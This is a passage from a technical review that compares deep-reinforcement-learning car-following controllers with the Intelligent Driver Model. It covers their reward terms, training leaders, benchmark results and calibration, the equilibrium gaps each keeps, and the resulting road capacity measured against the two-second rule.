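| | 20 m gap, leader at 5 m/s | 5 m gap, leader at 15 m/s | 50 m gap, leader at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu: safety term | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhu: headway term | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| **Zhu: total** | **−0.16** | **0.23** | **0.03** |
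| Hart: safety term, as printed | −0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Hart: gap term × 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| **Hart: total, as printed** | **0.15** | **0.14** | **0.44** |
| Hart: total with the usual formula | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

In the second column, the cars are 5 m apart at equal speeds, so neither safety term penalizes the follower. Tailgating only reduces its bonus, to 0.23 out of a possible 0.66 under Zhu and colleagues' reward and 0.14 out of 0.5 under Hart and colleagues', and both totals remain positive.

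Zhu and colleagues' reward is higher for following at 5 m than at 50 m if their program calculates headway as they define it, with the lead vehicle's length included. However, the adaptive cruise controller they built for comparison uses only the gap. If the reward also uses only the gap, it is 0.006 at 5 m and 0.06 at 50 m, so the longer gap scores higher.

At a 50 m gap, Hart and colleagues' follower still receives 88% of its maximum reward, while Zhu and colleagues' receives about 5%, so the latter has a strong incentive to close in. *Towards robust car-following based on deep reinforcement learning* (2024), a later paper from Hart's group, reports that conventional rewards can encourage aggressive approaches to other vehicles. A sharply peaked headway term is a plausible cause of this behavior.

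The last row includes the factor of one half that is missing from Hart and colleagues' printed formula for required deceleration. In the example state, the omission raises the penalty from 0.06 to 0.32. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it also makes the penalty start at a gap of 50 m instead of 25 m.

The two safety terms also respond differently to speed. Hart and colleagues' printed term starts earlier than Zhu and colleagues' at any closing speed above 8 m/s. Zhu and colleagues' penalty begins at a TTC of 4 s. At a low closing speed, gentle braking is then enough to avoid a collision, but at 24 m/s the car must brake at 3 m/s², its maximum. Above that speed, the penalty begins too late to prevent a collision. Such high closing speeds are unlikely in a traffic jam like the one on I-80, but they would matter when approaching a stationary car on an open motorway.

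For the same jerk, Hart and colleagues subtract 3.6 times as much as Zhu and colleagues. Both square the jerk, which favours gradual changes. Building up 2 m/s² of braking over ten time steps loses a tenth as many points as applying it in one. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides the jerk by its largest possible value and takes the fourth root, which penalises small jerks heavily. With Zhu and colleagues' action limits, the gradual build-up would lose 4.3 points and the sudden one 0.8, so a few abrupt changes would score better than many gentle ones. The same paper subtracts a fixed 50 points for a collision.

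### Shared parameters and a second policy

Hart and colleagues built their reward from IDM parameters: the desired time gap T, the minimum gap s₀, the comfortable deceleration b, the desired speed and the maximum acceleration. The default values are the same as in the worked example for the IDM. A researcher can therefore give both models the same numbers and compare the results. This is impossible with Zhu and colleagues' reward because its preferred headway comes from a fitted curve.

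The reward's parameters do not correspond exactly to the IDM's. The comfortable deceleration b affects braking at every moment in the IDM, but in the reward it only sets the level at which a penalty starts, and the network learns how to stay below that level. The reward also needs values that the IDM lacks, such as a comfortable jerk and the weights of the terms. Changing the driving style takes more work too, because a learned driver must be retrained, while an IDM user can enter a new time gap T.

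Hart and colleagues trained a separate policy for driving on an open road. It takes the car's speed and acceleration as inputs and has one hidden layer of 16 neurons. Its reward rises in proportion to speed, reaches 1 at the desired speed and drops to zero above it, with the same kind of jerk penalty as before. At each time step, the car calculates an acceleration from each policy and uses the lower one. The open-road policy therefore limits the follower's acceleration when the leader drives faster than the follower's desired speed, and the following policy takes over when the leader brakes.

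This minimum rule comes from IDM+, a variant of the IDM. The original IDM subtracts its braking term from the free-road acceleration, which is why its equilibrium gap grows large near the desired speed. Taking the minimum instead separates the goal of reaching the desired speed from the goal of keeping a safe gap.

### Recorded leaders and random leaders

Zhu and colleagues trained their driver to follow lead vehicles recorded on I-80. They used 938 of their 1,341 stretches of traffic for training and kept the rest for testing. Each training episode starts with the recorded speeds and gap. The leader then repeats its recorded motion while the learned driver controls the follower. The team ran 3,000 episodes in random order, so the driver followed each leader about three times.

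When a braking rule took over whenever the gap became too short, the average reward levelled off at 0.64 after about 250 episodes, close to the maximum of 0.66. The driver was therefore near its ideal headway most of the time, with almost no safety penalty. This is a good result for ordinary traffic, but it also means that emergencies made up very little of the driver's training experience.

Hart and colleagues generated their leaders with another Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, this time for speed:

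change in speed = 0.132 × (7.5 − v_L) × Δt + 3.847 × random step

where v_L is the leader's speed in m/s and the random step has a variance of Δt, the length of the time step in seconds. The first part pulls the leader towards 7.5 m/s, and the second pushes it up or down at random. The program replaces speeds below zero with zero and those above 16.6 m/s with 16.6. By calculation, the leader stands still for roughly 16% of the time and travels at the upper limit for 11%. Each episode lasts 50 s and begins with a 120 m gap and random speeds for both cars. The following policy reached its best average reward after about 8,900 episodes, or more than 120 hours of simulated driving.

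Hart and colleagues say they chose the parameters to reflect real leaders. However, the formula as written, with a time step of 0.1 s, typically changes the leader's speed by 1.2 m/s per step. This is an acceleration of 12 m/s², more than a normal car can achieve. Even over a full second, the typical change is about 3.6 m/s. Such a leader is more erratic than a human driver, which may be useful in training because the follower constantly has to deal with sudden braking.

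Hart (2025), in *Robustness of reinforcement learning based autonomous driving technologies*, argues for artificial leaders because critical situations are too rare in natural driving for a network to learn to handle them. Experiments in the 2024 paper support this, as drivers trained on real data collided in emergencies. Random leaders can also be generated in unlimited numbers. But they lack the patterns of real traffic, such as the steady slowing of a car approaching a red light, and a follower trained on them might learn more caution than it needs behind real ones.

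A third option is to add emergencies to otherwise ordinary traffic. In *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation* (2025), at each step the simulator has a 3% chance of making a randomly chosen car brake hard for up to 3 s. It also adds random errors to the measured distances so that the driver does not learn to rely on perfect sensors.

### What later algorithms changed

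Hart and colleagues planned to replace DDPG with TD3, which addresses one cause of DDPG's instability. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved that, under some basic assumptions, DDPG's critic tends to overestimate the value of actions. The critic's estimates always contain errors, and the actor moves towards actions the critic rates too highly. In car-following, if the critic overvalued a very short gap, the actor would learn to follow that closely. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, and it updates the actor less often so that the critics can improve between updates. In the paper's tests, TD3 outperformed the previous best methods on seven simulated control tasks. The benefit for car-following may be smaller, since Lillicrap and colleagues found that DDPG's estimates were accurate in simple tasks and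 worse only in harder ones.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) explores differently from DDPG, whose actor gives one acceleration for each state, with noise added separately. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) use an actor that gives a probability distribution over accelerations, and they reward it for keeping that distribution wide as well as for scoring highly. They report very similar performance across training runs, which DDPG often does not achieve. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) compared the two algorithms. Both handled the critical scenarios, but DDPG's accelerations were smoother.

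Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far the policy can move in one update. It takes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a set range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2 (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). The drawback is that PPO learns only from recent driving and can't keep reusing a large replay buffer.

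*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train a language model on mathematics problems with less computing power than PPO. GRPO has no critic. It generates a group of attempts and compares each one's score with the group's average. Liu and He applied it to car-following for the first time in *Modeling Human-Like Car-Following Behavior* (2025), and trained PPO and SAC drivers with the same reward for comparison. That reward measures how closely the follower's speed matches a recorded human's and subtracts 1,000 for a collision, but it has no term for jerk. All three learned drivers were far jerkier than the IDM, so changing the algorithm did not make up for the missing jerk term.

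## How the two are compared, and which is closer to human driving

Training produces a driver that scores well on its own reward. To test whether it is better than the IDM, researchers have both follow the same lead vehicles. Papers then tend to report that one model "outperforms" the other, which can mean that it stays closer to a recorded human's gaps and speeds, collects more of some reward, or drives more safely and comfortably. These criteria can easily conflict, since a model that perfectly imitates a tailgater drives badly.

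### Default, calibrated and matched parameters

The result also depends on how the researchers set the IDM's parameters. *CARL* (Poudel, Li and Li, 2024) took the easiest option and used default values from Treiber and Kesting's textbook. It compared the accelerations of simulated IDM cars with 172,000 accelerations recorded on the I-24 freeway. The simulated values lay mostly within ±0.5 m/s², while the real ones reached ±3 m/s², and the paper calls the simulated driving "timid". The parameters partly guarantee this result, because they cap the IDM's acceleration at 1 m/s². Some of the recorded spread may also be measurement error. A default IDM is a reasonable check that a new model works at all, but outperforming it is only weak evidence that the new model imitates human drivers well.

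Calibration instead searches for the parameter values that make the IDM best reproduce recorded driving. Most studies use a genetic algorithm. It starts with a few hundred random parameter sets, simulates a follower with each and measures how much the simulated gap differs from the human's. It then combines the best sets, changes some values at random and repeats the process until the error stops falling.

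A calibrated IDM is a good baseline for testing how well a learned driver imitates humans, but a poor one for testing safety, because a good fit also reproduces the humans' bad habits. Li and Okhrin (2021), in *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience*, calibrated the IDM on the same five I-80 leader-follower pairs that they used for testing. They compared it with a learned driver whose reward favoured safety and a 1.5 s time gap, and concluded that the human and IDM followers both drove too close. This is a fair criticism of the humans, but the IDM followed too closely only because it was calibrated to match them.

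Researchers can test which model drives better by giving both the same targets, so that a longer target gap doesn't give either one an advantage. Hart and colleagues did this with their default values when they compared time-to-collision behind the Naples lead vehicles.

### Imitating 20 drivers in Shanghai

The 2018 study by Zhu and colleagues is a pure test of imitation. For each of the 20 Shanghai drivers, they trained a separate set of models on 70 of the 100 following periods and tested them on the other 30. Each simulated follower began with the human's speed and gap and then drove the whole period without correction, so early errors could build up. The error measure was

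spacing error = √[ Σ(simulated gap − recorded gap)² / Σ(recorded gap)² ]

with a matching formula for speed.

The comparison covered the IDM, three reinforcement-learning drivers and three models that learned directly from examples. A reinforcement-learning driver rewarded for matching the human's speed came closest to human driving. It used the last second of driving as input instead of a single instant. On the test periods, its speed error was 5% and its spacing error was 18%, or a little over 3 m at the average recorded gap of 17.5 m. The IDM's errors were larger, but the exact difference is unknown because the paper shows them only in a bar chart, without figures.

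The team calibrated the IDM thoroughly. For each driver, they ran a genetic algorithm 12 times, with 300 parameter sets per generation and up to 300 generations, and kept the best result. But the algorithm minimised only the spacing error, so the IDM was not tuned for the speed score, on which the paper also ranks it.

The learned driver had a more important advantage because it was selected partly on test data. Zhu and colleagues trained it for 60 episodes per driver and kept the version with the lowest sum of training and test errors, but they fitted the IDM's parameters to the training periods alone. In the example they plot, performance levelled off after about 20 episodes, so they could choose from some 40 similar versions the one that happened to suit the test periods. They also tried several rewards and inputs for the learned driver, but only one form of the IDM, which had no reaction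 delay or memory of the past second.

A second test avoids the selection problem. The team ran each driver's models on all 100 periods from each of the other 19 drivers, whose data had not been used to choose the version. The learned driver again had the lowest errors of the seven models, so it probably drove more like these people than the calibrated IDM did, though how much more is uncertain.

In the same test, the learned model's spacing error depended on which driver it had trained on. Zhu and colleagues sorted the drivers into an aggressive group, with an average time gap of 1.73 s, and a conservative group, with 2.28 s. The error was 20% when the model was trained on one aggressive driver and tested on another, and 27% when it was trained on a conservative driver and tested on an aggressive one.

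Being closer to human driving does not make a model a good driver. The recordings of human driving include a gap of 16 cm, and Zhu and colleagues leave safety to a separate collision-avoidance system.

### A shared benchmark

Most studies can't be compared because they use different recordings, filters and error measures. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this in *FollowNet* by extracting about 80,000 car-following events from five public datasets with the same rules. The datasets were highD, NGSIM, recordings from Waymo's and Lyft's self-driving projects, and two sets of recordings from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment (SPMD), a US trial of connected vehicles. They tested five models, including the IDM, a DDPG driver and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which imitates recorded drivers using a memory of earlier time steps.

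The table gives the typical gap error in metres, which is the square root of the paper's mean squared error. The last column is based on the paper's collision counts because the percentages printed in the paper are ten times too high.

| Recordings | IDM | DDPG | LSTM | Events in which the LSTM collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | 5.2 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 0.4% |
| SPMD, first set | 19.2 | 14.1 | 8.4 | 11% |
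| SPMD, second set | 11.8 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 1.5% |
| Waymo | 6.3 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.5% |
| NGSIM I-80 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 1.7% |
| Lyft | 10.2 | 9.3 | 5.1 | 0 |

The DDPG driver was closer to the humans than the IDM on five of the six sets, and the IDM was closer on highD's fast motorways. Neither model had a collision. On three of the five sets, the DDPG driver's lead is only 7–9%. Each model has just one figure, with no spread across training runs, so a lead this small may be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same algorithm. The larger lead on the first SPMD set is also suspect, because the IDM hardly fits those drivers at all. Its gap is typically wrong by 19 m, and the average gap is only about 25 m. Either one set of parameters can't represent such varied driving, or the parameter search missed a better set.

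Chen and colleagues also found that the spacing reward from the 2018 study did not work on all the datasets. They rewrote it and added a penalty for collisions, but left the IDM in its standard form. Meixin Zhu, who led the 2018 study, is also the corresponding author of this paper, so the shared benchmark is not independent of the earlier work.

The LSTM had the smallest gap error of the three on every set, yet it hit the leader in one of every nine events in the first SPMD set, where the recorded human drivers had no collisions. Gap error is averaged over thousands of time steps, so the few seconds in which a crash happens have little effect on it.

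### One parameter set for everyone, or one for each trajectory

Chen and colleagues fitted a single IDM to each collection of recordings, while Zhu and colleagues fitted one per driver. In *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following laws from multi-source trajectory data*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared one shared parameter set per collection with a separate fit for each trajectory. They tested seven classical models, including the IDM, and a new five-parameter formula found with an AI-guided search.

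When fitted separately to each trajectory, the new formula had a typical gap error of 1.27 m on the I-80 recordings, 7.6% below the best classical model's error of about 1.4 m. In *FollowNet*, the errors on I-80 recordings were 7.4 m for the IDM and 6.9 m for the DDPG driver. The studies prepared the data differently, and Xu and colleagues tested each fit on the trajectory that had produced it, which makes every model look more accurate. Even so, the choice between individual and shared parameters seems to matter far more than the half-metre difference between the IDM and the learned driver. It can also change the ranking: the new formula came first with separate fits, but with shared parameters the paper calls it only "competitive".

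The IDM's score on I-80 also varies from paper to paper. Liu and He excluded the slowest traffic and do not describe how they fitted the IDM. Their mean squared errors correspond to 5.5 m for the IDM, 5.1 m for their own GRPO driver, 5.6 m for PPO and 6.0 m for SAC, so the IDM beat two of the three learned drivers. On recordings from Chinese trucks, all three learned drivers had smaller gap errors than the IDM. But the IDM matched the truck drivers' speeds best, with a typical error of 1.1 m/s against 1.6 m/s for GRPO, even though the learned drivers' reward measured speed.

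### The Naples cross-check

Hart and colleagues scored each model on its own objective and on the other's. They first calibrated the IDM on the Naples recordings, using only the first follower in the line. The fit minimised the sum of squared differences between the logarithms of the simulated and recorded gaps, so a 10% error counts the same at 5 m as at 50 m. The best-fitting values were a time gap of 0.83 s, a minimum gap of 4.9 m, a maximum acceleration of 4.32 m/s², a comfortable deceleration of 2.34 m/s² and a desired speed of 33.7 m/s.

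They then put these five values into their reward and trained a driver behind random leaders. It never followed a Naples car in training, and the five values were the only information it had from the human driver.

| | Learned driver | IDM |
|---|---|---|
| Squared log-gap error (lower is better) | 389.10 | 418.05 |
| Accumulated reward (higher is better) | 6,860 | 6,730 |

The reward result is expected, since the learned driver was trained to maximise that reward and the IDM was not. The gap error is more interesting, because the learned driver had a 7% lower error even though the IDM's parameters were calibrated to minimise it.

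Both differences are small, however. A time step can earn at most 0.5 points, so 6,860 points require at least 13,720 steps, or almost 23 minutes, nearly all of the 24 minutes of Naples data. Over the full 24 minutes, the typical gap error is about 16.4% for the learned driver and 17.0% for the IDM. The learned driver earns 95% of the maximum reward and the IDM 93%.

The comparison uses some 14,000 time steps, but each is nearly identical to the one before, and all come from one position in the line, in five runs on two days. Hart and colleagues do not break the result down by run, and they report only one learned driver from a training process they call unstable. Another training run or a few different followers could reverse a difference of 0.6 percentage points. The test does support the more modest conclusion that a driver trained without examples of human driving can match it about as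 closely as a calibrated IDM does, provided that its reward contains suitable parameters.

### What the fitted parameters mean

The calibrated desired speed of 33.7 m/s (121 km/h) is oddly high for a follower on the urban and rural roads around Naples. A driver's behavior behind another car reveals almost nothing about how fast they would like to go, so the calibration can give this parameter almost any value.

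Hou and colleagues had the same problem when they calibrated the IDM on 56 stretches of congested driving in Michigan, just under two hours in total, and got a desired speed of 144 km/h. The other parameters also differed greatly from those an earlier study had found in faster traffic. The time gap was 2.05 s instead of 0.97 s, and the comfortable deceleration was 0.50 m/s² instead of 2.18 m/s². An IDM calibrated on a free-flowing road is therefore a poor benchmark in a traffic jam, and the reverse is probably true too.

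The adaptive-cruise version of the IDM fitted the same Michigan drivers about equally well with a time gap of 1.25 s. At a steady 5 m/s, the two fitted models would keep gaps of 14.6 m and 8.5 m, so the fitted time gap evidently does not directly measure what a driver prefers. This weakens any matched comparison that uses calibrated parameters, as the Naples one does.

Hou and colleagues used video and pedal data to find where all five of their calibrated formulas went wrong. Drivers often lifted off the accelerator and coasted, letting the gap grow or shrink, while the models kept correcting it. In slow queues, some drivers let the car creep forward on the engine's idling power at up to 1.4 m/s. One driver stopped 3.5 m behind the leader, then stopped just over half a metre behind later in the same jam. The IDM always settles near its minimum gap, and a learned driver with the same inputs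 would probably settle on one distance too. Some of the error in every imitation study comes from human inconsistency, which neither kind of model can remove.

### Who runs the tests

Most of these comparisons come from teams introducing one of the models, and the new model usually does better. Hou and colleagues, who had no model of their own in the comparison, found a near tie, although they compared only formulas. This kind of bias can arise without bad faith, because researchers keep adjusting a new model until it works and rarely spend as much time on the IDM or try its improved versions.

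Li and Okhrin, for example, trained a DDPG driver in simulation, then continued its training with some of the Naples drivers' experience mixed in. They tried ten mixing ratios and chose 60% human data because that version drove best behind a 150-second Naples leader. They then compared it with the IDM behind the same leader. The five I-80 pairs were a cleaner test because they weren't used in training or in choosing the ratio. But five pairs are few, especially as Zhou and colleagues cite a 2015 sensitivity analysis in which the leader's trajectory mattered more than the model's parameters.

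Chance also plays a part, since two training runs with identical settings can produce different drivers. Li and Okhrin trained theirs with several random seeds (the starting points for the random numbers), but their comparison with the IDM shows only one follower per method. They used Hart and colleagues' reward with the same weights, but before they added the human data, their driver's time-to-collision fell to 0.48 s behind a Naples leader, while Hart and colleagues' driver never went below about 2 s. This difference may not be due to chance, because Li and Okhrin also used a simulator with realistic vehicle dynamics and a replay buffer one-fiftieth the size. Whatever the cause, a result from one trained network may not hold for another. Calibration is also partly random, so Zhu and colleagues repeated theirs 12 times. Xu and colleagues list a single seed.

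The problem of comparing the two models by the training reward is easier to correct. Hart and colleagues did so by adding a measure on which the IDM should have had the advantage. A better fix would be to add a safety or comfort measure that was used neither to train the reinforcement-learning driver nor to calibrate the IDM.

None of these comparisons includes a commercial driving system. Manufacturers generally keep their driving algorithms confidential, so researchers use the IDM and similar published models as baselines, according to *Calibration and Evaluation of Car-Following Models for Autonomous Shuttles* (2026).

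## The gaps each driver keeps

The IDM and a learned driver can follow at different distances even with the same target time gap. The learned driver usually settles near the gap that earns the highest reward. The IDM settles further back than the gap set by its parameters, and the excess grows as the car nears its desired speed.

### Why the IDM settles beyond its target

The equilibrium gap is the gap at which a follower neither accelerates nor brakes behind a leader at constant speed. The closing speed is then zero, so the IDM's desired gap reduces to its static part, s₀ + vT. Setting the acceleration to zero gives

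(v/v₀)^δ + ((s₀ + vT) / s)² = 1

and solving for s gives

equilibrium gap = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)^δ)

Treiber and colleagues published this result with the model in 2000 and noted that the gap is close to s₀ + vT only when the speed is far below v₀.

At the IDM's target gap, s₀ + vT, the braking term equals a, the car's maximum acceleration. The free-road acceleration fully offsets this only when the car is stationary. A moving car therefore brakes at its target gap, at a × (v/v₀)^δ, and drops back until the two terms balance.

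With the worked example's values (v₀ = 15 m/s, T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 2 m/s²), a car following a leader, both at 12 m/s, has a target gap of 2 + 12 × 1.5 = 20 m. Its free-road acceleration is 1.18 m/s², but at a gap of 20 m the braking term is 2 m/s², so the car slows at 0.82 m/s². The gap settles at 20 / √(1 − 0.8⁴) = 26 m. The table gives the result for other speeds.

| Leader's speed | Share of desired speed | Target, s₀ + vT | Equilibrium gap | Time gap |
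|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m/s | 50% | 13.3 m | 13.7 m | 1.8 s |
| 10.5 m/s | 70% | 17.8 m | 20.4 m | 1.9 s |
| 12 m/s | 80% | 20.0 m | 26.0 m | 2.2 s |
| 13.5 m/s | 90% | 22.3 m | 37.9 m | 2.8 s |
| 14.25 m/s | 95% | 23.4 m | 54.3 m | 3.8 s |
| 14.85 m/s | 99% | 24.3 m | 122 m | 8.2 s |

Behind a leader at exactly 15 m/s there is no equilibrium at all, and the follower keeps falling back, ever more slowly.

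The parameters a and b do not appear in the formula, so how hard the car accelerates or brakes does not affect the gap it settles at, but its desired speed does. With a motorway value of 33.3 m/s instead of 15 m/s, the same follower would settle 20.2 m behind the leader at 12 m/s. The desired speed therefore has a large effect on following distance near the top of the speed range, even though it seems to concern only empty roads.

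The same difference applies to Hart and colleagues' matched comparison, because the worked example uses their default values. At 12 m/s the gap term in their reward peaks at 20 m, and in steady following the IDM would keep a gap 30% larger than that, even though both drivers have a T of 1.5 s. Hart and colleagues do not report the 30% figure, which comes from putting their default values into the two formulas. When they compared time-to-collision behind the Naples leaders, they found that the IDM kept a slightly larger gap most of the time, and they attributed this to a more defensive driving style. The calculation suggests that part of the difference comes from the shape of the IDM formula. The size of that part depends on how often the leaders drove near 15 m/s, and real leaders seldom hold one speed long enough for a follower to reach equilibrium.

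Lowering the IDM's T would not fix the mismatch at every speed. A T of 1.11 s would bring the follower to 20 m at 12 m/s, but at 7.5 m/s it would settle about 2.6 m closer than the reward's target. Hart and colleagues used the original IDM formula, and Zhou and colleagues list unrealistic equilibrium gaps among its known limitations. Switching to IDM+ or the improved IDM would be a better remedy, because below the desired speed their followers settle at exactly s₀ + vT.

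### A learned driver's gap follows its reward

To test how well a learned driver keeps to its target time gap, Hart and colleagues trained three drivers with rewards that differed only in that target, which was 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 s. Each driver then followed the same recorded leader from Naples. Whenever the cars were moving, all three kept roughly to their own targets. The team calculated the time gap by subtracting the 2 m minimum gap from the distance between the cars and dividing the rest by the speed.

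At 12 m/s, the three targets correspond to gaps of 14, 20 and 26 m. At this speed, a learned driver with a target of 2.0 s therefore aims for the same gap as an IDM driver with a T of 1.5 s.

The driver with the 1.0 s target accelerated and braked harder than the one with the 2.0 s target, although the comfort term had the same weight in both rewards. Hart and colleagues explain that a short gap leaves fewer ways to drive both smoothly and safely. A close follower has to match the leader's speed changes almost at once because it has little room to let the gap shrink briefly while the leader slows. The gap target therefore also affects comfort, so differences in jerk between drivers with different gaps partly reflect the gaps themselves.

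Hart and colleagues had to train a new network for each target time gap, T. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by making T a fourth input, alongside the speed, the relative speed and the gap. One trained network can then drive with a T of 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 s.

The slope of the reward on each side of the target gap also matters, because it determines how much a driver loses by straying. *Macroscopic Characteristics* takes its gap term from an earlier paper by the same group, *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*. The term is deliberately lopsided because human drivers are more reluctant to go below their safe gap than above it. It peaks at 1 when the gap is s₀ + vT. For a target of 20 m, a gap that is 10 m too short scores 0.79 and one that is 10 m too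 long scores 0.92. Hart and colleagues' reward also falls more gently on the long side. A driver trained on either reward should tend to leave too much room when it misses its target.

### Ten cars on a loop

In *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car-following*, Shi, Ai and colleagues (2022) measured the gaps that several models kept in the same traffic. They simulated ten cars on a single-lane loop, five driven by learned models and five by the IDM, which stood in for human drivers.

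Their new drivers are "bilateral", meaning that they observe the car behind as well as the car ahead. The reward is Zhu and colleagues', which peaks at a headway of 1.26 s, with matching terms added for the safety and headway of the car behind. The team trained one version centrally, treating the learned cars as a single system, and another in a distributed way, with each car using only information about its own surroundings. For comparison, they trained a driver of Zhu and colleagues' type, which looks only ahead, and ran three formulas: the IDM, Gipps and a bilateral formula that moves each car towards the midpoint between its neighbours.

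| Driver | Average headway | Average jerk | Average TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 2.67 s | 0.229 m/s³ | 23.2 s |
| Bilateral formula | 2.18 s | 0.341 m/s³ | 29.0 s |
| Gipps | 1.76 s | 1.400 m/s³ | 19.7 s |
| Learned, bilateral, trained centrally | 1.73 s | 0.173 m/s³ | 22.4 s |
| Learned, bilateral, distributed training | 1.29 s | 0.163 m/s³ | 31.2 s |
| Learned, looks only ahead | 1.26 s | 0.215 m/s³ | 21.0 s |

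On this loop, the bilateral driver with distributed training did best overall. It followed at less than half the IDM's headway, yet had 29% less jerk and a longer average time-to-collision.

The headway column is less fair to the IDM than it looks, because the IDM wasn't aiming for the learned drivers' target of 1.26 s. That target is a headway, which includes the length of the leader, whereas the IDM's T covers only part of the gap. Behind a 5 m car, an IDM follower with a T of 1.26 s and a minimum gap of 2 m has a headway of at least 1.26 + 7/v seconds, which is 1.96 s at 10 m/s and 2.66 s at 5 m/s. In the same paper's disturbance test, on a straight road at 20 m/s, this formula gives 1.61 s and the IDM averaged 1.68 s. The 2.67 s on the loop would therefore fit slow traffic at about 5 m/s, or faster traffic close to the desired speed. Shi and colleagues state that their version of the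 Gipps formula doesn't depend on a headway target.

Average time-to-collision (TTC) is also a weak measure of safety, because a driver could have the best average in the table and still come closest to a collision. Long values from moments when the gap is barely shrinking dominate the average, and the result depends on how the researchers treat moments when TTC is infinite.

The reward alone does not determine the gap a learned driver keeps. The two bilateral drivers had the same reward, but the centrally trained one kept a headway of 1.73 s, nearly half a second longer than the other. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a trade of efficiency for comfort and safety, but the driver may equally have not fully learned its task. A reward target is a good guide to a learned driver's gap only if the training succeeds.

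### Shortening the IDM's gap

A modified IDM can also shorten the gap. *SEIDM*, a 2026 paper proposing another IDM variant, keeps the formula but multiplies its braking term by a risk factor raised to a power r. The risk factor is the larger of T divided by the actual time gap and 2.7 s divided by the time-to-collision, with a smooth transition where the two are nearly equal. The factor is below 1 when the follower has more room than it needs, which makes the car brake less, and rises above 1 when the follower is too close or closing fast, which makes it brake harder. With r = 0 the model is the ordinary IDM.

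The paper's test of the model ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 40 cars in each lane of a two-lane motorway. The cars had a desired speed of 100 km/h and a desired time gap (T) of 1.6 s, but a limit held them to 95 km/h. At that speed the target gap is 44.2 m. The ordinary IDM cars settled at a gap of 102.7 m, as the equilibrium formula 44.2 / √(1 − 0.95⁴) gives.

| | r = 0 (IDM) | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 (chosen) | r = 1 |
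|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after settling | 102.7 m | 91.4 m | 83.6 m | 76.3 m |
| Throughput, vehicles per hour | 925 | 1,039 | 1,136 | 1,244 |
| Peak braking in the emergency test | 4.05 m/s² | 4.42 m/s² | 4.79 m/s² | 5.32 m/s² |
| Duration of braking | 31.6 s | 24.5 s | 21.2 s | 16.7 s |

With the chosen setting, the gap shrank by 19% and throughput rose by 23%, while peak braking in the emergency test rose by 18%. When the leader braked suddenly in a two-car test, the final gap was 17.5 m, compared with 18.0 m for the ordinary IDM. These match the calculated steady gaps for the two models at about 10 m/s, so the leader probably slowed to that speed without stopping. Neither figure measures how close the cars came while braking.

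Traffic also settled sooner, in 25 minutes instead of 41. The IDM is slow to settle because its acceleration becomes very weak near the desired speed. In the paper's examples, followers with a time-to-collision above 10 s typically accelerated at less than 0.25 m/s², and some braked.

The throughput figures are slightly too high because they equal speed divided by gap, ignoring the length of the cars. With 5 m cars, throughput rises from 882 to 1,072 vehicles an hour. These flows are also for traffic at 95 km/h and are below the road's maximum. If more IDM cars joined, they would slow down and follow more closely. With these parameters, the calculated flow peaks at about 1,680 vehicles an hour at just under 60 km/h. The long equilibrium gap therefore mainly limits how much traffic the road can carry at high speed.

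Raising the desired speed would have been a much simpler change and would have shortened the gap further. The desired speed in the test was only 5 km/h above the limit, and the equilibrium formula inflates the gap most when the two are close. With the 120 km/h that Kesting and colleagues use for cars, and the same 95 km/h limit, the unmodified IDM would settle at a gap of 56.8 m, which is shorter than the modified model achieved with any setting in the table.

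Cars driven by the Krauss model, also in the test, settled at a gap of 44.3 m within seconds. *SEIDM* calls this implausibly short and a violation of realistic safety margins, but the IDM's own parameters give a desired gap of 44.2 m, almost exactly the same. The cars also started at the IDM's desired distances, so the Krauss cars probably had little to adjust. The paper's objection to the Krauss cars' emergency braking, which reached 7 m/s², is more convincing.

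### Safety margin or lost road capacity

CEDR's *Distance between vehicles* (2010), a survey of European road authorities, found that most countries teach or apply a two-second rule for following distance, and in some it is law. Slovenian Police quote a statutory minimum of the distance covered in two seconds, or one second in a slow-moving convoy. Luxembourg's transport ministry gives the same two-second minimum in its *Awareness campaign "Respect my Space"*. The thresholds for punishment are much lower. According to CEDR, Dutch drivers risk a fine below one second, as do Finnish drivers above 60 km/h, and the limit in Austria is 0.4 s.

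The two-second rule is based on human reaction times. SWOV's *Headway times and road safety* (2012), a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute, gives a range from under one second to about two. Two seconds therefore gives nearly every driver time to start braking before reaching the point where the leader began braking. The rule assumes that both cars then brake about equally hard, so it does not leave room to stop if the leader hits something and stops dead.

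The table compares gaps at 95 km/h by the time they allow and the traffic they permit, assuming 5 m cars.

| Follower at 95 km/h | Gap | Time gap | Vehicles per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, desired speed 100 km/h | 102.7 m | 3.9 s | 882 |
| *SEIDM*, r = 0.6 | 83.6 m | 3.2 s | 1,072 |
| IDM, desired speed 120 km/h | 56.8 m | 2.2 s | 1,538 |
| Two-second rule | 52.8 m | 2.0 s | 1,644 |
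| Krauss | 44.3 m | 1.7 s | 1,928 |
| One-second threshold for fines | 26.4 m | 1.0 s | 3,026 |

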